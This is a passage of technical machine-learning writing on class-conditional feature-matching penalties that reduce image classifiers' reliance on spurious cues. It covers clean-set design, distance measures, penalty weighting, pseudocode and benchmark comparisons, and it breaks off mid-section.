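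Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, measured how much accuracy is lost with a different within-class penalty, which uses an adversary to remove dependence on the cue. One task was to tell odd digits from even ones, with colour as the cue and individual digits correlated with colour. When the correlations were reversed at test time, the within-class penalty reached 58.5% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for ordinary training. It also did worse than ordinary training on three of the other six data sets, though by only 0.6 points on one of them. Their own method, which infers subtypes within each class and conditions on those instead, reached 85.2% on the digits.

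### What within-class independence still guarantees

The causal argument survives as a claim about average loss. Within one class, let L₁ be the average loss on examples with the cue, L₀ the average loss on those without it, and p the share with the cue. The class's average loss is

p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₀

If predictions are independent of the cue within the class, L₁ equals L₀ and the value of p does not matter. A classifier trained where 95% of waterbirds appear on water would then have the same expected loss in a forest where 5% do. Makar and D'Amour prove this for data in which the label causes the input. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, prove it without a causal diagram. They assume only that the class proportions and the distribution of inputs within each group are the same in training and in use.

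Yi and colleagues also cover the realistic case where some dependence on the cue remains. When the cue's frequency changes, the average loss can change by at most the gap between L₁ and L₀, averaged over the classes. If the gap is 0.4 for waterbirds and 0.1 for landbirds, and the classes are equally common, the average loss can change by at most 0.25. A clean set with cue labels is enough to estimate these gaps, but a small set gives only rough estimates.

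Equal class averages alone do not provide this guarantee, as the earlier example with scores of 1, 5 and −3 showed.

Under the same theory, overall matching is the wrong target here. Makar and D'Amour assume that part of the input carries all the information about the label, is unaffected by the cue, and can be recovered. This assumption excludes the scanner example. When it holds, the best predictor with a constant loss satisfies within-class independence. That predictor violates overall independence whenever the cue and the label are correlated, so an overall penalty pushes training away from it.

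### Cats and dogs

*Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) made an early direct comparison of the two kinds of penalty. It used eleven training sets, each with 2,469 images of cats and dogs, with dark or light fur as the spurious cue. In the first set, all dogs were light and all cats were dark. Each later set raised the share of dark dogs and light cats by ten percentage points. The test set was unbiased.

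They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. They measured dependence on fur colour with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure that, like the MMD, compares more than averages. The table shows test accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Dogs with dark fur | Ordinary training | Overall penalty | Within-class penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
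| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| 50% (no bias) | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 60% | 86.6% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| 70% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.9% |
| 80% | 82.9% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The within-class penalty beat the overall one at every level of bias in the table, by up to 4.2 points, and the gap was generally larger when the bias was stronger. It beat ordinary training by at most 1.8 points, and did worse than ordinary training at the 60% level. Much of the difference between the penalties therefore comes from the harm done by overall matching. With only three runs, gaps of about a point are weak evidence. At the two extremes, where fur colour and species coincided exactly, all three methods scored between 60% and 63%.

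Reimers and colleagues found a larger difference on 600 synthetic images in which every cross was green and every square violet, with small random variations in hue. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy was 84.6% with the within-class penalty, 74.4% with the overall penalty and 81.9% with ordinary training. In both experiments the penalty used the cue's value for every training image, so neither shows how well a comparison with a small clean set would work.

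### A checklist for within-class matching

- **Does the label give rise to the input?** If so, match within classes. If people assign the label in response to the input, and a common cause links it to the cue, match overall.
- **Is the cue irrelevant to the true label?** Reimers and colleagues give predicting absence from work as a poor fit for their method, because pregnancy links sex to the outcome itself.
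- **Will mainly the cue's frequency within classes change in use?** The guarantee does not cover new class shares or groups that look different.
- **Does the biased set contain every combination of class and cue?** If all photographs of aquaplaning come from one test track, they offer no comparison between locations. A clean set can supply the missing group, but that group's average then rests on the clean set alone.
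- **Are the groups within a class otherwise alike?** If subtypes go with the cue, balance them or match within each subtype.
- **Does the class look the same whatever the cue?** Makar and D'Amour warn that heart conditions appear very differently in the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so age would be a poor cue to match away.

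## Assembling the clean set and writing the penalty

The clean set comes first, because its composition limits what the penalty can remove.

### Collecting the clean set

For a cue with two values, half of the clean examples in each class should have the cue. Otherwise, the clean examples should be as similar as possible to the biased ones. If the photographs come from the same cameras and places, go through the same cropping and compression, and show the same mix of species, the background is almost the only difference Version A of the penalty can act on.

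If a pool of images already has cue labels, selecting from it is enough. If the inputs are easy to edit, pasting birds onto new backgrounds can supply the missing combinations. Otherwise someone has to collect new examples with the cue in mind. The labels needed for training depend on which averages the penalty compares:

| | Biased set | Clean set |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | class | class |
| Version B, averages from the biased set | class and cue | none |
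| Version B, averages from the clean set | class | class and cue |

The part of the clean set kept for testing needs cue labels even with Version A, because measuring worst-group accuracy requires knowing each test example's group. A cue label can be a stand-in for the cue. Veitch and colleagues give the example of using a review's star rating as a measure of its sentiment.

The clean set should include every combination of class and cue. If a class is missing, it has no clean average, so Version A cannot apply the penalty to it. If a cue value is missing, the penalty becomes uneven across classes. If every clean photograph had a land background, for example, the cue frequency would differ from the biased set by 0.95 for waterbirds but by only 0.05 for landbirds. For the same distance between groups, the landbird penalty would be 1/361 of the waterbird penalty. The set would also contain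 no landbirds on water, so it could not be used to measure how well the model does on one of the two rare groups.

### Reserving examples for testing

Examples used in the penalty cannot also be used to test the result, because training has already pulled the class averages together on those images. The clean set therefore has to be split into separate examples for the penalty, for choosing settings and for the final test.

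Hedegaard, Sheikh-Omar and Iosifidis (2020), in *Supervised Domain Adaptation*, found a common mistake in how researchers split small sets of this kind. Researchers typically drew a few labelled target images per class for training, such as three, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over repeated random draws. An image used to test the model in one run could be used to train it or choose its settings in another, so the test images were not independent. Drawing a validation set within each run did not solve the problem. Their corrected protocol sets aside one fixed test set first, then draws the training and validation examples for every run from the remainder.

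The same order suits a clean set, though every reserved example leaves fewer for the penalty. If each group has 60 images, an equal split gives 20 each for the penalty, validation and testing, and one test error changes a group's accuracy by five percentage points. Training twice, with the penalty and validation examples swapped in the second run, can make more use of the images, while the test images stay out of both runs.

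### Choosing the distance

For one class, let m and m′ be the two averages that should agree. In Version A, they are the averages over the biased data and the clean set, and in Version B, they are the averages with and without the cue.

**Squared distance between averages.** The simplest choice is

‖m − m′‖²

The penalty requires only class averages, which are easier to estimate from a few examples than covariances or whole distributions. A penalty of zero also has an exact meaning for a linear head, by the theorem in *LEACE*.

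Deng and colleagues divide this distance by the number of features, which matters when copying their penalty weight. The last hidden layer has 512 features in a ResNet-18 and 2,048 in a ResNet-50, so their default weight of 20 is equivalent to a weight on the undivided distance of about 0.04 for the ResNet-18 and about 0.01 for the ResNet-50.

They also tried two other penalties. One penalised alignment between the line joining the two class averages and the line joining the overall averages with and without the cue. The other penalised the share of total variance along the second line. In a single run on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 38.3% with ordinary training, 37.8% with the alignment penalty, 39.5% with the variance penalty and 61.1% with the squared distance. Both alternatives use overall averages, which mix the cue with the label.

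**Distance scaled by feature covariance.** Let Σ be the covariance of the representation within a group. The scaled distance is

(m − m′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − m′)

For a linear head with weight vector β, the average scores differ by β·(m − m′), and the scores within a group have standard deviation √(βᵀΣβ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the formula gives the largest squared ratio of that difference to that standard deviation that any linear head can reach, so it measures how well the best one could separate the averages.

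The drawback is that with 2,048 features, Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate from the small clean set. It has to be estimated from the biased set, usually with a small constant added to the diagonal to make it invertible. Without cue labels, Σ can only describe variation within a class, which includes variation caused by the cue, so the penalty levels off when the cue is strong.

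A version that needs less computation keeps only the diagonal of Σ and divides each squared difference by that feature's variance. This can miss a cue stored in a combination of features. Suppose one feature holds the cue plus a large random number and another holds the random number alone. The cue is faint in the first feature and absent from the second, but subtracting the second from the first recovers it exactly.

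**Class-conditional MMD.** The maximum mean discrepancy uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two representations are:

MMD² = average of k within the first set + average of k within the second set − 2 × average of k across the sets

With k(u, v) = u·v, this is the squared distance between averages. A Gaussian kernel, k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²), also detects differences in spread and shape. In the earlier example, every waterbird on water scored 1 and the waterbirds on land scored 5 or −3. The squared distance between averages is zero, but the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 5 is 0.19.

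*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) applies this penalty to the predicted log-probabilities. It sums three Gaussian kernels with bandwidths 1, 5 and 10 to avoid having to find a single suitable bandwidth. The MMD is a good choice when the groups of a class have visibly different spreads and there are enough examples to estimate those spreads.

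An intermediate option matches the average and the standard deviation of each feature:

Σⱼ [(mⱼ − m′ⱼ)² + (sⱼ − s′ⱼ)²]

where s and s′ are the standard deviations. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, use this distance for patients who have had different medical tests, which is a different problem from removing a cue. In the example with scores of 1, 5 and −3, it equals 16.

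**Pairwise contrastive distance.** Motiian and colleagues' loss compares individual examples. For a biased example and a clean example at distance d, it adds

½·d² if they share a class, and ½·max(0, ε − d)² if they do not

The second part pushes different classes at least ε apart. Three clean and 20 biased images of a class give 60 pairs, but these pairs contain no more information about other clean images than the three clean images do. The loss also shrinks the spread of each class, which may remove useful differences between its subtypes. Pairs from different classes greatly outnumber same-class pairs, and Hedegaard and colleagues report that researchers commonly limit the ratio to 3:1.

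**Matching average predictions.** Predictive group invariance, from Ahmed and colleagues, compares what the whole network predicts on average. Let p and p′ be the average predicted probabilities in the two sets. A common measure of their difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σₖ pₖ·log(pₖ / p′ₖ)

where k runs over the possible labels. A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73, while scores of 5 and −3 give an average probability of 0.52, so the penalty in the example is 0.09. This choice makes sense when only the predictions matter and the representation may keep the cue.

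The penalty becomes weak when the network memorises its training data. If every training waterbird gets a probability close to 1, both averages are close to 1 and the penalty almost disappears, even if the network misclassifies new waterbirds on land. This can happen in Version B when it uses the biased set, and is less likely in Version A if the clean examples stay out of the classification loss.

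### The layer and the rescaling loophole

A penalty on averages usually goes on the last hidden layer, because only a linear head follows it. Matching the head's outputs instead constrains that head but can leave the cue in the representation, where a new head trained on biased data could use it again.

At a hidden layer, the squared distance depends on the scale of the features. In the two-number model with a = b = 1, waterbirds average (1, 0.9) in the biased set and (1, 0) in the clean set. Suppose the noise in each number has a standard deviation of 1 and the head has weights (2, 1). The network can divide its features by 10 and multiply the head's weights by 10 without changing any prediction. It can also do the same to only the cue's number and its weight.

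| | Original | Both numbers divided by 10 | Cue's number divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head's weights | (2, 1) | (20, 10) | (2, 10) |
| Average score, waterbirds on land | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance | 0.81 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Squared distance, averages scaled to length 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.008 |
| Distance scaled by covariance | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The plain penalty falls by 99% in both cases, although the classifier depends on the background exactly as before. Weight decay, a standard extra loss on large weights, does little to prevent this. With a typical coefficient of 0.0001, the larger head in the second column adds about 0.025 to the loss, while the drop in the penalty lowers the loss by 0.80 at λ = 1.

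Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure depends on the scale of the features. On CelebA with a ResNet-18, adding the penalty to ordinary training reduced the squared distance per feature from 0.090 to 0.001. They did not report the size of the features, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the features shrinking, although their probes suggest some information about the cue was lost. Konti and colleagues found that matching shrank their representations, and they divide distances by the standard deviation of the features when comparing models.

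Normalisation makes the penalty independent of scale, but the types differ in which kinds of shrinking they handle. Scaling each average, or each representation, to length 1 handles uniform shrinking but fails when only the number representing the cue shrinks. Covariance scaling handles both, because the noise in a feature shrinks along with the cue. The diagonal version is enough in this example because the cue has its own feature.

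Other penalties avoid uniform shrinking. A penalty on average predictions does not change when the head compensates for smaller features. In the contrastive loss, shrinking raises the second part by bringing different classes within the margin ε. Hedegaard and colleagues' own loss divides the total squared distance between same-class pairs by the total between different-class pairs, so it does not depend on scale.

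If the code treats the variance as a constant when it computes gradients, the penalty can still push the features to shrink at every step, even though shrinking them doesn't lower the penalty once the variance is recalculated. The gradient therefore has to pass through the variance as well as the averages.

When the clean set is small, a reasonable default is to divide each feature by its standard deviation within a class and then take the squared distance between the class averages. Comparing this version with the full covariance version on held-out data can reveal a spurious cue that remains in a combination of features.

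### Averages from small batches

Networks train on small random batches, and a batch may contain almost no examples from a rare group. A random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about 56% of batches contain fewer than two. In CelebA, about 70% of batches of the same size contain fewer than two blond men.

BiasFlow, the toolkit from Deng and colleagues, handles this with the following rules for each combination of class and cue:

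1. If the batch contains at least two examples, use their average and let the gradient pass through it.
2. Update a stored average to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch average. The first batch with at least two examples sets the initial value.
3. If the batch contains fewer than two examples, use the stored average, which carries no gradient.
4. If there is no stored average yet, leave out the comparison.

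The toolkit averages the penalty over the classes for which both averages are available. When there are several cues, such as the background and the object in UrbanCars, it computes a penalty for each cue and averages them.

When one average comes from memory, only the other group's representations get a gradient from the comparison. When both come from memory, the comparison still adds to the reported loss but has no effect on the backbone, so the logged penalty can be above zero even when matching is inactive. Stored averages also go out of date as the backbone changes. The batches behind a stored value are nine updates old on average, which is about 20 training steps for waterbirds on land, a group updated in 44% of batches. Deng and colleagues did not test other values of the 0.9 setting.

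Averages of two examples are also very noisy, which inflates the squared distance. If n and n′ examples produce the two averages, then

expected squared distance = true squared distance + S/n + S′/n′

where S and S′ are the spreads of the two groups around their own means. In the two-number model each spread is 2. With two waterbirds on land and 28 on water, the noise terms add 1.07. If b = 0.5, the true squared distance is only 1, so more than half of the measured value is noise. Lowering it rewards the network for compressing each group as well as for removing the cue. Estimating the spreads from the batch and subtracting the two noise terms corrects this on average, though individual values can then be negative.

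Version A allows a simpler solution because the clean examples have their own data loader. Every batch can include a fixed number of clean examples from each class, or the whole clean set if it is small enough. Konti and colleagues similarly build batches with patients from every group and skip any class with fewer than two patients from a group.

Clean and biased examples should go through the network together, with the same random cropping and other augmentation. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales features using the mean and variance of the current batch. In separate passes, each set would get its own rescaling, which could hide a real difference between the sets or create a false one.

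### Holding the clean average fixed

The gradient can move both averages towards each other, or the code can treat the clean average as a constant so that the gradient moves only the biased one. The main reason to treat it as a constant is to avoid memorisation. Deng and colleagues train on Waterbirds for 300 epochs (passes through the training set) with batches of 128, or about 11,000 steps. If every batch also held half of a small clean set, the network would process each clean photograph more than 5,000 times, compared with 300 times for a biased one. A large network could then lower the penalty by changing how it represents those few clean photographs, without changing how it represents new ones. If the clean average is a constant, the gradient can lower the penalty only by changing how the network represents thousands of biased examples.

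In the two-number model, treating the clean average as a constant does not change the slope of the penalty with respect to b. The slope is 1.62b either way, because the cue is evenly split in the clean set, so its number averages zero there whatever the value of b. If 60% of the waterbirds in the biased set and 95% of those in the clean set had water behind them, treating the clean average as a constant would make b grow.

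The clean average has to be recalculated as training proceeds, because a value saved at the start would tie the biased examples to the features of an untrained backbone.

BiasFlow holds one side of the comparison constant whenever a rare group's average comes from memory. Konti and colleagues instead match every group to a learned target for its class, so both the target and the representations change during training. Neither paper compares the two approaches, so the argument for a fixed clean average depends on the reasoning about memorisation.

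### Choosing the penalty weight

At the start of training, the representation contains little information about the classes, and a strong penalty may make them harder to learn. BiasFlow therefore sets λ to zero for the first five epochs by default. It can then raise λ in equal steps. With a maximum of 20 and a ramp of ten epochs, λ would be 2 in epoch 6, 4 in epoch 7 and 20 from epoch 15. Chen and colleagues tuned the starting epoch, trying values from 100 to 700 in runs of 800 epochs.

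No single maximum weight suits every problem. Chen and colleagues searched weights from 0.1 to 100 for small networks on coloured digits, and from 0.0001 to 0.01 for the language model BERT. The size of the penalty under BiasFlow's default weight of 20 also depends on the network. On CelebA, after ordinary training, 20 times the squared distance per feature is 1.8 for a ResNet-18 but 0.36 for a ResNet-50. For comparison, guessing between two classes gives a classification loss of 0.69. One way to start is to choose λ so that the penalty is about a tenth of the classification loss after the warm-up, then try zero and values several times larger and smaller.

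The choice of validation data for comparing these values can matter more than the range of values tried. Chen and colleagues tested this on images of digits with two cues, a colour and a small patch. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so the best possible accuracy without the cues was 75%. They split the training images into two groups using the method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), which infers the groups from an ordinary model's predictions. They then applied either the class-conditional MMD or predictive group invariance.

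| Data used to choose settings | MMD | Predictive group invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Biased validation images | 51.4% | 51.1% |
| 5,000 images with uninformative cues | 65.1% | 64.3% |

These are accuracies on test images where neither cue predicted the label, so guessing would score 50%. With biased validation data, the search tended to select models that still used the cues. The effect was much smaller on a language task where the cue was word overlap between two sentences. Better validation data added about a point or less on that task.

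Deng and colleagues varied λ on CelebA with a ResNet-18, adding the penalty to several training methods. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains an ordinary model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. DFR retrains only the head, on balanced data. DebiAN looks for unknown biases and trains against them. The table shows worst-group accuracy from one run per setting.

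| Method | No penalty | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.3% | 48.9% | 55.6% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| JTT | 75.7% | 78.8% | 78.6% | 76.1% | 0.0% |
| DFR | 79.6% | 75.6% | 79.4% | 81.1% | 77.2% |
| DebiAN | 66.5% | 66.1% | 71.7% | 77.2% | 46.7% |

JTT collapsed at λ = 30 partly because of checkpoint selection. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training, and these experiments kept the one with the highest average validation accuracy. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA's training images, so in data with that mix, a checkpoint that misclassified all of them would lose less than one point of average accuracy. Choosing by worst-group accuracy instead gave 73.9%, which was still below JTT without the penalty, so the penalty weight was also too high.

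Deng and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 20 for most methods and 1 for JTT, which already gives the examples it got wrong 50 times the usual weight. They suspected that the two corrections compete, but the sweep does not establish this. The lowest weight in the sweep was 5, so it did not test 1. One run per setting is too few to separate close results such as 78.8% and 78.6%. The large drops are more informative, because they show that a weight that still helps ordinary training can badly damage a model that already has another correction.

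Too much penalty has several recognisable signs:

- **Accuracy falls in every group of the held-out clean data.** A loss confined to groups where the cue agrees with the label is expected.
- **The classification loss rises as λ ramps up and does not recover.** *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* notes that mapping every input to the same value can satisfy an invariance condition, and a heavy penalty pushes the network in that direction.
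- **The class averages move closer together relative to the spread within each class.** Konti and colleagues guard against this with an extra loss that keeps the targets of different classes distinguishable to the head.
- **Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy favour very different checkpoints.** This happened with JTT at λ = 30.

Some failures show up only on held-out clean examples. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (2021) describes "over-matching", where the training sets' representations match perfectly within each class and the model classifies the training sets without error, but it still makes errors on new data. This can happen because infinitely many representations can satisfy the matching condition on the training sets, and some of them do not carry over to new data.

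### One training step

The pseudocode below uses Version A with diagonal scaling and a fixed clean average. It scales the features before stopping the gradient. If it stopped the gradient first, the clean average would stay constant while the biased features shrank, and the penalty would again depend on scale.

```
# stored[k]: running clean average for class k, empty at first
# weight(epoch): 0 during warm-up, then rises to the chosen lambda

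xb, yb = next biased batch            # for example, 128 images
xc, yc = next clean batch             # at least 2 per class, cue balanced

r = backbone(join(xb, xc))            # one pass, same augmentation
rb, rc = split r into biased and clean parts

loss = cross_entropy(head(rb), yb)    # clean images left out

# variance of each feature around its class average
# keep the gradient through v
v = within_class_variance(rb, yb)
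zb = rb / sqrt(v + 0.00001)
zc = rc / sqrt(v + 0.00001)

penalty = 0
count = 0
for each class k:
    clean = stop_gradient(mean of zc where yc = k)
    if stored[k] is empty:
        stored[k] = clean
    else:
        stored[k] = 0.9 * stored[k] + 0.1 * clean

    if the biased batch has at least 2 examples of class k:
        biased = mean of zb where yb = k
        penalty += mean over features of (biased - stored[k])^2
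        count += 1

if count > 0:
    loss += weight(epoch) * penalty / count

update backbone and head using the gradient of loss
```

The running average makes the clean reference steadier when each batch holds only part of the clean set. Using it loses no gradient here, because the clean average is treated as a constant anyway. If every batch contains the whole clean set, the current average can replace the running average.

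Leaving the clean images out of the classification loss makes the network less likely to memorise them. Hedegaard and colleagues instead include the target images in that loss, with an adjustable share of the weight. This trains the head on some unbiased examples, but the clean average may then be computed from memorised images.

For Version B, the loop compares, within each class, examples that have the cue with examples that lack it. It follows BiasFlow's rules for groups with fewer than two examples. The gradient passes through both averages whenever the batch has enough examples of both kinds.

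## Measuring the effect on classifiers

Researchers can judge a matching penalty by training the same network with and without it and comparing worst-group accuracy on held-out images from every group. Both versions need the same data and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. Several runs of each show how much the result varies by chance.

Rare groups often have few test images as well as few training images. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, so one image changes that group's accuracy by 0.56 percentage points. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error is about 3.7 points. Repeated training runs do not reveal this error, because every run is tested on the same 180 images.

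### Gains from matching group averages

Deng and colleagues made this comparison for ordinary training and for JTT, DFR, DebiAN, LfF and GroupDRO, five methods that already correct for bias. LfF (Learning from Failure) trains a deliberately biased network and uses its mistakes to choose which examples to emphasize when training a second network. GroupDRO, from the paper that introduced Waterbirds, gives the most weight in training to the groups with the highest loss.

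The experiments used Version B of the penalty, with cue labels on every training image. The table shows worst-group accuracy without and with the penalty, averaged over three runs. In the two-cue version of CelebA, the task is to recognise a smile and the cues are sex and youth.

| Method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, two cues | UrbanCars | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
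| Ordinary training | 43.9 → 54.6 | 49.1 → 50.6 | 40.3 → 53.9 | 56.7 → 82.7 | 79.0 → 83.2 |
| LfF | 58.7 → 61.7 | 55.9 → 62.6 | 49.1 → 67.7 | 67.7 → 85.6 | 79.4 → 86.5 |
| JTT | 81.1 → 82.2 | 80.2 → 82.1 | 62.7 → 69.3 | 56.7 → 60.1 | 80.8 → 80.9 |
| DFR | 80.6 → 81.9 | 81.3 → 85.4 | 73.9 → 75.7 | 78.1 → 83.9 | 91.3 → 91.4 |
| DebiAN | 64.4 → 65.4 | 62.6 → 64.1 | 46.9 → 58.4 | 63.7 → 79.6 | 80.1 → 87.9 |
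| GroupDRO | 86.3 → 88.0 | 88.0 → 88.5 | 55.7 → 68.3 | 74.1 → 87.5 | 88.8 → 89.9 |

Every average rose, but the gains ranged from 0.1 to 26.0 points. The largest gain came from adding the penalty to ordinary training on UrbanCars, where average accuracy on data like the training set fell by only 1.1 points.

JTT gained almost nothing on Waterbirds, perhaps because its penalty weight was only 1. The squared distance between group averages fell only from 0.013 to 0.004 per feature.

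With ordinary training on CelebA, the gain was 10.7 points for the ResNet-18 but only 1.5 for the ResNet-50. The same λ gives a much weaker penalty on the ResNet-50, so a fair comparison would tune λ for each network.

Several details make the exact size of these gains uncertain:

- **Ordinary training is unusually strong on Waterbirds.** It reaches 79.0% here, compared with 60.0% in the original 2019 experiments and 62.6% in those of Zhang and colleagues. The penalty's gain of 4.2 points is much smaller than these differences between set-ups.
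- **Two sets of CelebA results disagree.** In the single-run sweep of penalty weights, LfF with λ = 20 reached 82.8%, but the three-run average in the table is 61.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The sweep chose checkpoints by average accuracy and the table by worst-group accuracy, which should favour the table. Deng and colleagues do not explain the gap.
- **One column for UrbanCars is probably wrong.** For GroupDRO, the paper lists identical figures for average and worst-group accuracy, down to the standard deviations.

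### A watermark on ImageNet

Deng and colleagues also tested the penalty on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They added a watermark to training images with probability 0.5 and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for 90 epochs, with and without the penalty. The penalty used a label for whether an image had the watermark.

On the watermark test, accuracy rose from 52.6% with ordinary training to 75.6% with the penalty. Both models scored 76.0% on clean images, so the penalty recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to the watermark, with no visible loss on clean images. On four other tests of altered images, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, so the benefit was largely specific to the labelled cue.

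This study shows that the penalty can work at scale, but it may not test reliance on a spurious cue. The paper gives the probability of a watermark and mentions no link to particular classes. If every class was equally likely to have one, the watermark didn't help predict the label. A network trained with watermarks on half of its images should then have handled them fairly well, and the paper doesn't explain why ordinary training did so badly.

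### Averages combined with a worst-group loss

SCER, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds two terms to GroupDRO's worst-group loss. The spurious term penalizes the head for weighting the spurious direction, and the core term encourages it to use the direction in which the class shifts the group averages. Comparing SCER with ordinary training therefore measures the combined effect of the worst-group loss and both added terms.

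On Waterbirds, SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training and 78.6% for GroupDRO. Much of its lead over GroupDRO depends on how well GroupDRO was tuned. Park and colleagues also compared SCER with published results for GroupDRO with early stopping, which ends training before the network overfits the rare groups:

| Data set | GroupDRO with early stopping | SCER |
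|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| CelebA | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| MultiNLI (contradiction between sentences) | 73.5% | 77.9% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments, four groups) | 80.4% | 82.9% |

The lead on Waterbirds shrinks from 12.6 points to 1.0. The largest lead is now on a language task.

Ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, show more clearly what the extra terms contribute. The next table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on coloured digits whose colour matches the label 95% of the time.

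| Loss | Coloured digits | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group loss alone | 70.7% | 89.0% |
| With the core term | 71.6% | 91.0% |
| With the spurious term | 71.6% | 91.1% |
| With both | 71.6–72.8% | 90.7–91.4% |

On the digits, the best result used both terms. On CelebA, raising the weight of the spurious term from 0 to 1 while keeping the core term did not improve accuracy, which went from 91.0% to 90.7%. The 89.0% for the worst-group loss alone is a GroupDRO result taken from another paper, so some of the two-point gain over it may come from differences in set-up. SCER's overall results are good, but they are weak evidence that suppressing the cue's direction helps on CelebA, and they provide little evidence about adding a distance penalty to ordinary training.

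A small clean set might also help when the training data lacks a group entirely. Park and colleagues created this problem by removing one combination of digit class and colour from the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 59.6% with SCER, 44.1% with GroupDRO and 9.7% with ordinary training.

The other experiment replaced true cue labels with groups inferred from an ordinary model's behaviour. When the inferred groups agreed with the true ones more than 95% of the time, average accuracy was 72.6% with SCER and 68.2% with GroupDRO, although the results varied by several points between runs. When agreement fell to about 70%, average accuracy dropped by 7.5 points to 65.1% with SCER and by 13.6 points to 54.6% with GroupDRO.

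### Earlier evidence from inferred groups

Predictive group invariance (Ahmed et al., 2021) is the closest of these methods to Version A. It matches average predictions within each class, but it has to infer which training examples are unbiased.

The tests used coloured digits and photographs of objects that the researchers cut out and pasted onto plain colours or real scenes. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, on images whose colour or scene usually goes with a different class. The last column gives the results of matching the distributions of features within each class, using the MMD.

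| Data | Ordinary training | Matched average predictions | Matched feature distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 38.7% | 98.5% | 97.9% |
| Objects on plain colours | 1.1% | 51.6% | 27.4% |
| Objects on scenes | 29.2% | 36.3% | 35.9% |

Matching average predictions did best on all three, but it lowered accuracy more on data like the training set. For objects on plain colours, accuracy on such data fell from 90.6% to 78.2%, compared with 89.9% after matching feature distributions.

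The inferred groups were about 97% accurate for the digits but only 80% accurate for objects on scenes. Matching average predictions on scenes reached 42.7% with the true groups, compared with 36.3% with the inferred ones. A clean set assembled by hand would avoid errors in the inferred groups, but the digits experiment doesn't show what a few dozen minority examples would achieve, because it had thousands to average, a fifth of the training set.

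In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested predictive group invariance on the standard benchmarks alongside their own method, Correct-N-Contrast. It pulls together examples of the same class and pushes apart examples of different classes that an ordinary model treats alike.

| Method | Cue labels in training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
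| Ordinary training | none | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| Predictive group invariance | inferred | 79.5% | 95.5% | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | inferred | 88.5% | 90.9% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | true | 90.1% | 92.4% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| GroupDRO | true | 89.9% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 93.9% |

Correct-N-Contrast came close to GroupDRO without using true cue labels in training. The ordinary model's guesses about the cue were 94.7% accurate on Waterbirds and 84.0% accurate on CelebA. On coloured digits, replacing a quarter of the true cue labels with random ones reduced worst-group accuracy from 80.6% to 53.2%.

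SCER and the penalty from Deng and colleagues came later and returned to group averages. Neither paper tests Correct-N-Contrast or predictive group invariance, and Deng and colleagues did not test SCER either. Matching averages has therefore not been compared directly with matching individual examples, and the set-ups differ too much to compare the published figures.

### Why a small penalty proves little

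A falling penalty shows that the optimiser is working, but it is not independent evidence that the model has stopped using the cue, because training lowers the penalty directly. The network can also lower it by shrinking its features, as the rescaling example showed.

On CelebA, the squared distance per feature with the penalty was 0.001 or less for all six methods on the ResNet-18, but a new linear classifier could still tell men from women with 61.4% to 86.6% accuracy, depending on the method. On the ResNet-50, adding the penalty to GroupDRO raised the distance from 0.019 to 0.022, while worst-group accuracy rose from 88.0% to 88.5%.

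Distances between individual examples can mislead too. Zhang and colleagues compared two simplified versions of their method on Waterbirds. One pushed apart any two examples of different classes, and the other pushed apart examples for which the ordinary model made the same prediction. The version based on predictions left birds of the same class on different backgrounds about 7% further apart. But they estimated that its representation contained only about a tenth as much information about the background, and its worst-group accuracy was higher, at 86.1% compared with 82.2%.

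A measure that does not control for class can get worse even when the penalty succeeds. Deng and colleagues track the alignment between two lines, one joining the class averages and the other joining the overall averages of examples with and without the cue. In the two-number model with b = 0, these lines coincide, so the measure reaches its maximum of 1 even though the backbone does not use the background.

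### A fresh head on a frozen backbone

High worst-group accuracy does not show that the backbone has stopped encoding the cue, because the head may not be using it. That may be good enough for a finished classifier, but it matters if someone later trains a new head on the backbone with biased data.

The test is simple:

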